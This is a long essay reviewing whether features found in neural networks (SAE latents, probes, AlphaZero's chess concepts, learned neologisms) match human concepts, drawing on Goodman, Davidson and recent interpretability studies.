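At least one attempt to repeat the result failed. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one researcher reported accuracies above 90% for two separate properties but at most 75% for their XOR. A probe can reach 75% without representing the XOR. If the four combinations of the properties are equally common, a probe that detects whether at least one property is present is wrong only when both are, which is a quarter of the time.

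The simplest explanation for the successes is that XORs appear as a by-product of other computation. Write a and b for the two properties, each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then combine it with the directions for a and b:

XOR = a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

Any neuron will do if the effect of both properties together differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a layer with random weights usually has many such neurons. The comments describe a similar effect in trained models, where computing one property interferes slightly with computing another. The direction for "mentions Alice" then shifts a little in positive reviews, and a probe can use the shift.

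Some XORs may instead be useful. The word "not" reverses whether a statement is true, so a model that keeps track of truth may need to combine "contains 'not'" with whether the rest of the statement is true. Another suggestion in the comments is that models compute many combinations early on and use only a few later. Marks doubted that the particular XORs in the experiments were useful, so a model would have to have learned to compute XORs in general. One commenter expected both kinds of explanation to be partly right, with the accidental combinations weaker than those a model uses.

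Here too, as Belinkov warns, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. If a probe accurately detected "either Alice or a good review, but not both", few people would conclude that the model uses that concept.

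## When a plausible label does not fit the feature

A label can name the wrong concept even when it scores well and the model has really learned the feature behind it. A labeller usually sees only a few dozen passages that activate a latent, and many different concepts can fit those passages. This casts doubt on the argument's fourth premise, that each feature covers the same cases as the human concept with its name and plays the same role.

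### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that two concepts can agree on every case examined so far and disagree on the next one. He illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. If a gemologist examines a thousand emeralds before t and all of them are green, then all of them are also grue. Her records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

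The passages used to label a latent can fit more than one label. Suppose a latent responds to any word that begins with "coff", and that 98% of the passages that activate it are about coffee and 2% are about coffins. If a labeller sees 40 of these passages, drawn at random, there is about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that none of them mentions a coffin. "Coffee" and "words beginning with 'coff'" would then both fit every passage it saw, and it would probably write "coffee".

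Whether "coffee" is the simpler concept depends on the language used to define it. Goodman argued that this is true of simplicity in general. English speakers have to mention the time t to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to mention t to define "green". A language model reads text as tokens, so a string of letters could well be a simpler concept for the model than a drink.

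Goodman's solution was that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. Automated labellers favour entrenched words too. Favouring them is sensible when predicting the colour of emeralds, but it is a poor way to test whether a model shares human concepts, because it assumes that the model divides things up as people do.

Unlike the gemologist, researchers can run any text they like through the model today. However, they will test text about coffins only if it occurs to them to try it.

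### Coffee, coffins and exposure

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for such cases in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 latents at each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

One latent mostly fit its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and on mentions of coffee in German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences that ranged from unrelated to clearly about coffee. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they pushed it in the opposite direction, the model no longer named coffee as part of a Swedish breakfast. The latent did not respond to some specialist words, such as "ristretto" and "portafilter", but it roughly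 passes both of Freiesleben's tests.

A latent in a later layer was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to "coff" in general, including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin. When the researchers pushed the latent strongly in the negative direction, the model wrote "casket" instead. It could still write about the object, so the latent seems to control a string of letters and not the concept of a coffin. Another latent, labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

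The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was too narrow, because the latent was also active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera to get the right exposure. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model wrote that photographers can change the way a picture looks, instead of writing that they can change the exposure of an image.

In these cases, the text that activated the latent matched what the latent did to the output, and only the label was wrong. Better labels would be "the letters 'coff'" and "the word 'exposure'". People can understand both, so neither latent is evidence of an alien concept. But they are much weaker evidence of shared concepts than the original labels suggested, because a system can track four letters without any concept of drinks or funerals.

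Other labels are harder to correct. A latent labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Another latent, whose label mentioned climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The matching latent was the most active of the five on only two of the five lists, barely better than the one list expected by chance.

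Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to warn against generalising from successes, so the examples do not give a failure rate. The same paper describes three more latents that passed both tests, one for regret and sadness, one for lists, and one for "would have" and similar phrases. The failures show that a reader can't tell from a label alone whether a latent would pass the tests.

### Latents that miss cases

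The "coff" latent covers too much, but a latent can also cover too little, and the usual label tests are bad at detecting this. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a latent labelled "harmful requests" is active on only half of those passages. If a test compares passages that activate the latent with 20 random passages that don't, only about one in 100 such tests will include a harmful request that the latent missed, so the label will look accurate.

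Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly for texts that should activate a latent but don't. They collected 15 passages that activated a latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a label, so a bad label could not affect the result. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

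Most of the latents tested in an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 were active on two or fewer. Some of the 82 may be due to chance, since a latent that is active on 80% of such texts overall would be active on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, but chance can't explain the 23.

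The failures were not due to flaws in the new texts either. In a blind test, people compared new texts that had failed to activate a latent with real passages that had activated it, and rated 79% of the new texts "indistinguishable" from the passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real passages that had activated the latent.

The 6% figure probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they drew, leaving out rare ones and those that depended on more than a few words of context. The test also uses only texts very similar to the original passages, so a latent whose label is broader than those passages may miss many more cases of the labeled concept. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000.

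### Absorption and splitting

One cause of these gaps is the sparsity penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain it with the word "short", which always starts with S. Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. When the model reads "short", the activation is s + t. An SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

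- Two latents, with directions s and t, each have the value 1. The values add up to 2.
- One latent, with the direction (s + t)/√2, has the value √2. The total is about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours the second because it has a smaller penalty. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", although it is active for other words that begin with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed the general one's direction.

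The effect appeared in a small artificial example with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words that begin with S fairly well, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to give the word's first letter. When the researchers first took out the part of the latent that pointed along a probe's direction for "starts with S", removing the rest made no significant difference. The model therefore used the information that "short" begins with S, even though the more general latent was inactive.

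Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in larger and sparser SAEs. They studied only features for first letters, so the rate for other concepts could be higher or lower.

Goodman had found a similar difficulty in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to derive qualities such as colours from resemblances between experiences. If green never appears without black, Carnap's method can't pick out green as a separate colour. Goodman called this "constant companionship". "Short" likewise never appears without its first letter, and training an SAE doesn't favour using two latents for things that always occur together.

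Absorption makes a label wrong about the latent, but not necessarily about the model's own concept. In this study, linear probes recognised first letters better than the best latents of any SAE did, so the model may well represent "starts with S" without the latent's odd exceptions. A mismatch between a latent and a human concept is therefore only weak evidence that the model's concept differs from people's.

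Splitting is less harmful. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Each has an accurate name, and together they nearly cover the concept "starts with L".

### Hidden mixtures

A latent can also respond to two unrelated things while its label mentions only one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the hypothetical example of a latent for both Socrates and Los Angeles. Suppose both are equally common, and the labeller writes "Socrates". In a detection test where half the passages activate the latent, the label fits half of those and correctly rejects nearly all of the others. Its score is

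0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

That is about the same as the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues reported for a large SAE. The typical latent could therefore be a mixture, but it could also be a single concept with a vague label.

Zhang and Wang also measured each latent's share of the total activity, which they call its dominance. If two latents are active on a token, with values of 2 and 5, their shares are 29% and 71%. In hundreds of SAEs, the latents with the largest average shares had systematically less accurate labels, and more of them had near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang conclude that some SAEs that score well on the usual measures still mix several concepts in the latents that matter most.

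An average label score counts every latent equally, regardless of how often it is active. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activity on each token, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, those ten would get only 0.06% of the weight in that average.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

All these tests concern which cases a latent covers. A latent can pass them and still have little influence on what the model does with the concept. Templeton and colleagues found signs of this in Claude 3 Sonnet. As Ronge and colleagues point out, a latent's activation level was a poor guide to how much the output changed when researchers switched it off.

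*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Arad and others, which found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are distinct from those that control it in the output. People use one concept both to recognise coffee and to order it. If a model uses different latents for detection and control, no single latent does everything the human concept does, although a group of them might.

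Mueller and colleagues themselves studied latents that do have an effect. They generated sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, most latents responded to only one property, which looks like good news for the labels. For each category, such as "past tense" or "science", the researchers then chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on it, set that latent to five times its highest normal value and measured what changed:

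selectivity = change in the intended category / total change in categories of the other properties

The intended category became more likely, but many unrelated categories changed too. Average selectivity for the standard SAE design was 0.25 to 0.30. A score of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine categories, so each is about half as large as the intended change. The best latents scored around 1.

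A latent that is active only for past tense can therefore also push the model towards a different subject or mood. This may partly reflect the unusual strength of the intervention, and the sentences came from a simple artificial grammar. Even so, the experiment shows that a label can precisely describe what activates a latent without precisely describing what the latent does. Ronge and colleagues saw something similar when they steered a model with a tennis latent. At low strength, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that strength. They used a single random seed, so the switch to soccer may have been chance.

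### Animals and cages

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier. In 4.7 million trials, people had picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. The researchers generated 20 million such choices from VGG-16 by treating the two images with the most similar activations as the pair that belonged together. They then used the same method on both sets of choices to find the dimensions that best predicted them, such as how animal-like or round an object is. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

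Many of the network's dimensions had sensible labels, and the usual checks largely supported them. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture mattered to a dimension, generated pictures to maximise it, and edited colours, shapes and backgrounds.

The differences appeared only when the researchers compared matching dimensions from the two lists and looked for objects that scored high on one and low on the other. Both lists had a dimension for animals, but some animals that scored high on the human dimension scored very low on the network's, where cages, mesh and some natural objects scored high. A dimension for string also included things that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

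The best-matched pairs of dimensions had a correlation of about 0.8, and the rest were lower. Even at 0.8, 36% of the variation in one dimension is unexplained by the other, which leaves ample room for mismatches such as the cages. Unlike absorption, this mismatch is hard to blame on the method, since the researchers used the same method for people.

These dimensions are not SAE latents, and VGG-16 learned only to sort photographs into categories. The human dimensions depended more on what an object is or does than on how it looks, while the network relied more on appearance. This visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions, so models that learn from language may match people better. Still, the study is a clear warning against relying on checks of the network alone, because every such check had supported the labels.

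### Functional concept proxies

A dimension that is high for most animals and also for cages would help to sort zoo photographs from kitchen photographs, for much the same reason that a person's concept of an animal would. But it would wrongly indicate an animal in a photograph of an empty cage.

Boge (2024), in *Functional concept proxies and the actually smart Hans problem*, calls this kind of thing a functional concept proxy, a part of a network that sometimes gives it an ability that people get from having a concept. As Freiesleben summarises the idea, a proxy plays a concept's role in inference in certain contexts but doesn't capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. A person who has the concept of an animal knows that animals eat, that they can die, and that cages are for keeping them in, but the network's dimension may have none of these connections.

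Boge argues that networks have proxies instead of concepts. If he is right, the fourth premise is false even when labels score well, because a good score shows only that a feature covers the right cases in the contexts researchers tested. But researchers can partly test whether a given feature is a proxy by looking for contexts in which it stops working, and by changing it to see whether related conclusions change too. If changing a coffee feature also changed what the model inferred about caffeine, breakfast and Brazilian exports, the feature would look much more like a concept than if the change affected only the word "coffee", which would suggest a proxy.

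### How close a match is close enough

Sharing a concept doesn't require perfect agreement, even between people. One person counts coffee-flavoured ice cream as a mention of coffee and another doesn't, and few people could say exactly where "regret" ends and "sadness" begins.

A fairer standard is that a feature should agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. Suppose two people each mark 100 out of 1,000 passages as being about coffee, and they agree on 85. Together they marked 115 different passages, so their overlap is 85/115, or 74%. If a latent is also active on 100 passages and shares 70 of them with the first person, their overlap is 70/130, or 54%, which is clearly worse than the overlap between the two people. This measure leaves out passages that neither side marked, because if those counted, a latent that was never active would agree with the first person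 on 90% of the 1,000 passages.

Two of the studies above include a human yardstick of this kind. People called only 83% of the real passages indistinguishable, which let Tian and colleagues dismiss the objection that their new texts were poor. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, people's choices were consistent enough that a perfect model could have explained about 91% of the variance in how similar they found the objects. The network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55, which corresponds to about 30% of the variance. The 91% comes from pooled answers, so it doesn't show how much individuals differ.

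The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. People who share a concept mostly disagree about borderline cases, but these mistakes involve clear ones. A coffin is clearly not coffee, "short" clearly begins with S, and a cage is clearly not an animal. Vague concepts don't explain such mistakes, even if they are rare.

Goodman's view of definitions suggests a standard for comparing the roles of concepts that is neither too strict nor too loose. He held that a good definition need not have the same meaning as the original term, or even cover the same objects. For example, a point in space can be defined through sets of straight lines or through sets of nested spheres, and both definitions work because they preserve the relations between points. Likewise, a model's version of "coffee" could have a very different internal form from a person's and still count as shared if it is connected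 in similar ways to the model's versions of "caffeine" and "cup", and not to its version of "funeral".

By these standards, the first coffee latent plausibly matches the human concept, although the evidence is only a few sentences and two steering examples. The "coff" latent and the network's animal dimension do not match the concepts in their labels. A safety team would need a stricter standard, because a latent for harmful requests could overlap with each of two people's judgments as much as those judgments overlap with each other, and still miss some requests that both people recognise as harmful.

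## Concepts that models may use and people lack

A biased search for concepts misleads people only if models have concepts that the search would miss. It is hard to give an example of a concept that models have and people lack, because anyone who can explain the concept already has it. Researchers can show that a model had a concept before any person did, but only if they have a good record of what people knew.

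Chess has such a record, since players have been writing down games for centuries and have named many patterns. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by training on games against itself, without using any human games.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar concepts in the program's neural network. They used positions from 100,000 human games to train linear probes at every layer, at many points during AlphaZero's training. Their concepts included 116 that they coded themselves, along with parts of the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position. Some were simple, such as having both bishops, and others were more complex, such as how freely a side's pieces can move.

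Many of the probes worked well, though few were perfect. As a control, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board and on the network before training. For many concepts these control probes did badly, and the accuracy of probes on the network rose sharply only after about 32,000 training steps, so the network had learned something that made the concepts easier to read. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in pieces alone. The best weights ended up close to the piece values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

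This is better evidence for shared concepts than similar results from language models, because AlphaZero can't have copied the concepts from people. It also supports the natural abstraction hypothesis in one small domain. But probes find only the concepts researchers look for, and some other results suggest that AlphaZero's network contains more. When McGrath and colleagues split its activations into parts without using labels, most of the parts in later layers remained unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats also matched AlphaZero's activations increasingly well at first during training, then less well as the program became even stronger.

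Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations. However, a drop in a probe's accuracy shows only that a human concept has become harder to read linearly, not that an alien concept has replaced it. Stockfish's formula for threats is also only a rough version of what a grandmaster means by a threat, so AlphaZero could have moved away from the formula and towards the human concept.

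### Searching for concepts absent from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched directly for concepts that people lack. A famous example of what they hoped to find is move 37, which AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. But a single brilliant move may come from looking further ahead rather than from a new concept, so they wanted ideas that apply in many positions.

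AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took a line of play that it preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and recorded the network's activations along both. They then looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the activation on the worse one. If v stands for a concept, the preferred line has at least as much of it at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

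One of the layers they searched has 16,384 units. In a space that large, it is easy to find some direction that meets a limited number of conditions, so a candidate means little until it has passed further tests. Schut and colleagues used three filters:

- **Late learning.** They searched only positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move.
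- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fitted each candidate and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions for grandmasters' games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%.

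Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass the filters (1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729). The filters removed useless directions as well as familiar ideas, and may have removed some unfamiliar concepts that the student couldn't learn, so this rate of about 2% doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people lack.

The novelty filter also compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. A candidate concept that passes the filter is therefore less typical of human play than of AlphaZero's, but people may still know it.

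### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

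| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. If the gains and losses are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, with eight gains, three zeros and two losses, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of about seven, which is much weaker evidence of improvement.

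It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker versions of AlphaZero, they found that positions for one concept taught the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. They acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though players this strong already do that routinely.

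In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual piece values. But the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king, and White came out ahead. Without that advance, White would have had a losing position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

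The researchers couldn't say exactly what all the puzzles for this concept had in common. They described the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but warned that this description might not fully capture it.

### Unshared but teachable

Many human concepts are combinations of simpler ones, so this concept could be new to the grandmasters even though its parts, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, are both old ideas. A knight fork is just a knight attacking two pieces at once, but a beginner who knows how knights move doesn't have the concept of a fork until they notice it or someone points it out.

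If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, then people can be taught concepts that they don't yet share with a model. Under Freiesleben's definition, such a concept becomes a human concept as soon as one person can use it and communicate it to others. The grandmasters had perhaps partly met this definition, since they could sometimes use the ideas but nobody had a good description of them. The claim that a model shares our concepts can therefore go from false to true without any change in the model.

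People lack a concept only if no one has it. Schut and colleagues chose champions for their study because they expected AlphaZero's concepts to lie just beyond what the best players know. To most people, a champion's concepts are nearly as unfamiliar as AlphaZero's. Checking whether anyone has a given concept is harder in most fields than in chess.

The study gives a little support to the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a model. But the study kept only teachable concepts, so it can't show what share of a model's concepts are teachable. Like the filters for nameability, its filter for teachability would exclude any concept that neither a network nor a champion could learn from examples.

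### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of describing unfamiliar concepts by teaching with puzzles. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take another approach, arguing that people should coin words for machine concepts and teach models new words for human ones. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so their argument isn't independent evidence of a difference.

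In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Partly to avoid bias, Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Labeling the "coff" latent "coffee" with a subscript M would have helped in the same way, since people might then have looked for differences between its concept and the human one.

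Any machine concept may be describable in ordinary language, though the description could be long. People can therefore lack a word for a concept without lacking the concept. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy and friendly warmth, but English speakers can understand the explanation. Having a word makes a concept easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" and "boat" combine in "houseboat".

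Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In two of their three experiments, the word stood for a human concept, either the length of a response or the variety among several responses. In the third, they tried to capture a concept of the model's own. They had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, and then asked for answers that were "extremely" that word or "extremely not" that word. Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, it wrote an effusive one in the first case and refused in the second. The word seems to have captured part of Gemma's standard for a good answer, but people can easily understand a preference for an effusive recipe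 over a refusal.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the single-sentence answers used in training. The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

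Two models respond to the word "lack" in a way that few people would predict, but the concept it expresses is brevity, which people already have. The models differ from people here in vocabulary, and an odd word can make a familiar concept look foreign. A person who heard "a lack answer" might even guess that something should be missing from it.

The same researchers tested whether a model's descriptions of its new words were accurate by replacing each word with its description. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%. But a description can pass this test without being quite right. For a word they had trained to produce incorrect answers, the model described the answers as incomplete, incoherent or cut short. Anyone who follows that description will probably give wrong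 answers, so it could pass the test, but it is inaccurate because wrong answers can also be complete and coherent.

In an independent test on Mistral 7B, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, 2025) trained one new word to elicit short answers and another to elicit answers suited to children. An ordinary English instruction worked about as well as the new word for short answers. It worked better for answers suited to children, closing 86% of the gap, compared with 69% for the new word.

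When Park and colleagues asked the model about the word for children's answers, it occasionally made up words of its own, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suggest that the model was trying to write the new token and got confused, because it had never been trained to produce it. If so, it was not naming a concept for which English has no word. It was also able to explain "poornessily" in plain English.

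### Sparse autoencoders as discovery tools

SAEs may be well suited to finding unfamiliar concepts, since nobody has to specify a concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend them for discovery in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They also cite the disappointing results on detecting known concepts, and a large comparison in which prompting and further training each steered a model's output better than SAE latents did.

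Their main example of discovery is generating hypotheses. Researchers train an SAE on a set of texts, such as news headlines, and look for latents that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click. The latents had labels such as "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Cats or cat-related topics". These concepts were unknown only in the sense that nobody had specified them beforehand. The researchers discovered that a familiar concept might matter for a particular outcome.

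Peng and colleagues also define a concept, for their purposes, by its description in natural language. This definition suits social scientists, who need hypotheses they can state, but it rules out finding a concept that nobody can describe. Someone looking for unfamiliar concepts would have to start with the latents that this kind of study leaves out.

Protein models offer a better chance to do this, because biologists keep databases of what parts of proteins do. Researchers can use these databases as a record of existing knowledge, much as they use old games in chess. For example, the zinc-binding latents that Jedryszek and Crook found match known biology.

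A latent that matches nothing in a database is harder to interpret. If the database covered 60% of the real patterns in proteins, 40% of an SAE's latents could be unmatched even if every latent tracked a real pattern. An unmatched latent may also be an artefact or a mixture of patterns. But if it seems to mark a functional site in proteins, biologists can test that in a laboratory. A positive result would be good evidence that the model had picked up a pattern before people did. There is usually no equivalent experiment for a puzzling latent in a language model.

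### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

All these searches depend on the assumption that people could recognise an unfamiliar concept. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) challenged an extreme version of that assumption in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", where he argued against the idea that two groups could have such different concepts that neither could translate the other's language.

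Davidson asked what reason we would have to think that some creatures' noises are a language if nobody could translate any of them. We recognise speech by making sense of some of it, so evidence that nothing can be translated is also evidence that nobody is speaking. Davidson rejected the reply that the creatures could be saying many true things we can't translate, because he thought we have no grasp of truth in another language that is independent of translating it.

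Davidson also considered partial failures of translation. To interpret people, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can only start by assuming that they agree with us about most ordinary things. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast is in a different place.) Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position or use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can only choose between these explanations because you agree about boats, masts and nearly everything else.

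If Davidson is right, nobody could tell that a model had concepts if all of them were completely different from ours. Its latents would look like noise. Researchers' failure to find such a model is therefore weak evidence about what models are like, and any model we recognise as having concepts will share some of them with us. Davidson himself drew the stronger conclusion that the idea of completely different concepts makes no sense.

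His argument allows for partial differences, but we can make sense of them only against a background of agreement. The grandmasters and AlphaZero share the rules and aim of chess, and both usually value a queen above a bishop. This allowed the grandmasters to see a queen sacrifice as a clever plan instead of a blunder. Davidson's problem with the yawl arises here too. AlphaZero may have a different concept of material from a grandmaster's, or the same concept and a different opinion about when material matters. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material, which sounds more like a difference of opinion.

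Models are also easier to study than Davidson's speakers in one respect. Researchers can change a model's activations and observe the effects, so they can learn that a feature does something useful before they know how to translate it.

### What a good candidate would look like

An uninterpretable latent is usually a poor candidate for a concept that people lack, because it may be an artefact, a mixture or something that a better-informed person could name. A good candidate would have to be stable and causally active, and several people or systems working independently would have to find it hard to label.

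A stable feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE, and preferably when they retrain the model too. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an early version of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that human concepts developed very consistently in a second training run. But in a well-known opening where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good, AlphaZero preferred the first by 89% to 6% in one run and the second by 93% to 2% in another. An unfamiliar feature that appears in only one run may therefore be a quirk of that run.

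A feature is causally active if changing it changes the model's behavior in ways researchers would expect from the feature's usual activity. Teaching a concept's positions to another network shows that those positions have something useful in common, but AlphaZero may not rely on the direction researchers used to find them. Researchers could test this by removing the direction from AlphaZero's activations and checking whether it stops finding the plans in those positions but still plays well otherwise.

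Repeated failure to label a feature is worth much less without the other two criteria. Suppose that 1% of latents stand for concepts that people lack and always defeat labellers, while a labeller fails on 20% of the others. After one failure, the chance that a latent stands for such a concept is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%

If three labellers fail independently, the chance rises to about 56%. But labellers' failures are rarely independent. If half of the ordinary failures come from latents that no one can label, such as noise, three failures raise the chance to only about 9%. Asking more labellers then doesn't help much unless researchers first remove the noise by checking for stability and causal effects.

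The labellers should also differ in what they know and how they work. A biochemist can recognise a pattern that a language model misses, and looking at a latent's effect on the output may explain it when looking only at the input does not. Three prompts to the same model would count as little more than one attempt.

Teaching by example can help with the remaining cases. If people who can't describe a feature learn from examples to predict when it activates, it is probably neither noise nor an arbitrary mixture, and they may be acquiring a new concept. If people can't learn it but another network can, the feature has a pattern that those people can't yet learn. The AlphaZero concepts do well on this test because weaker networks learned them and grandmasters seem to have partly done so. They would be stronger candidates if a second AlphaZero, trained from a different starting point, also used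 them.
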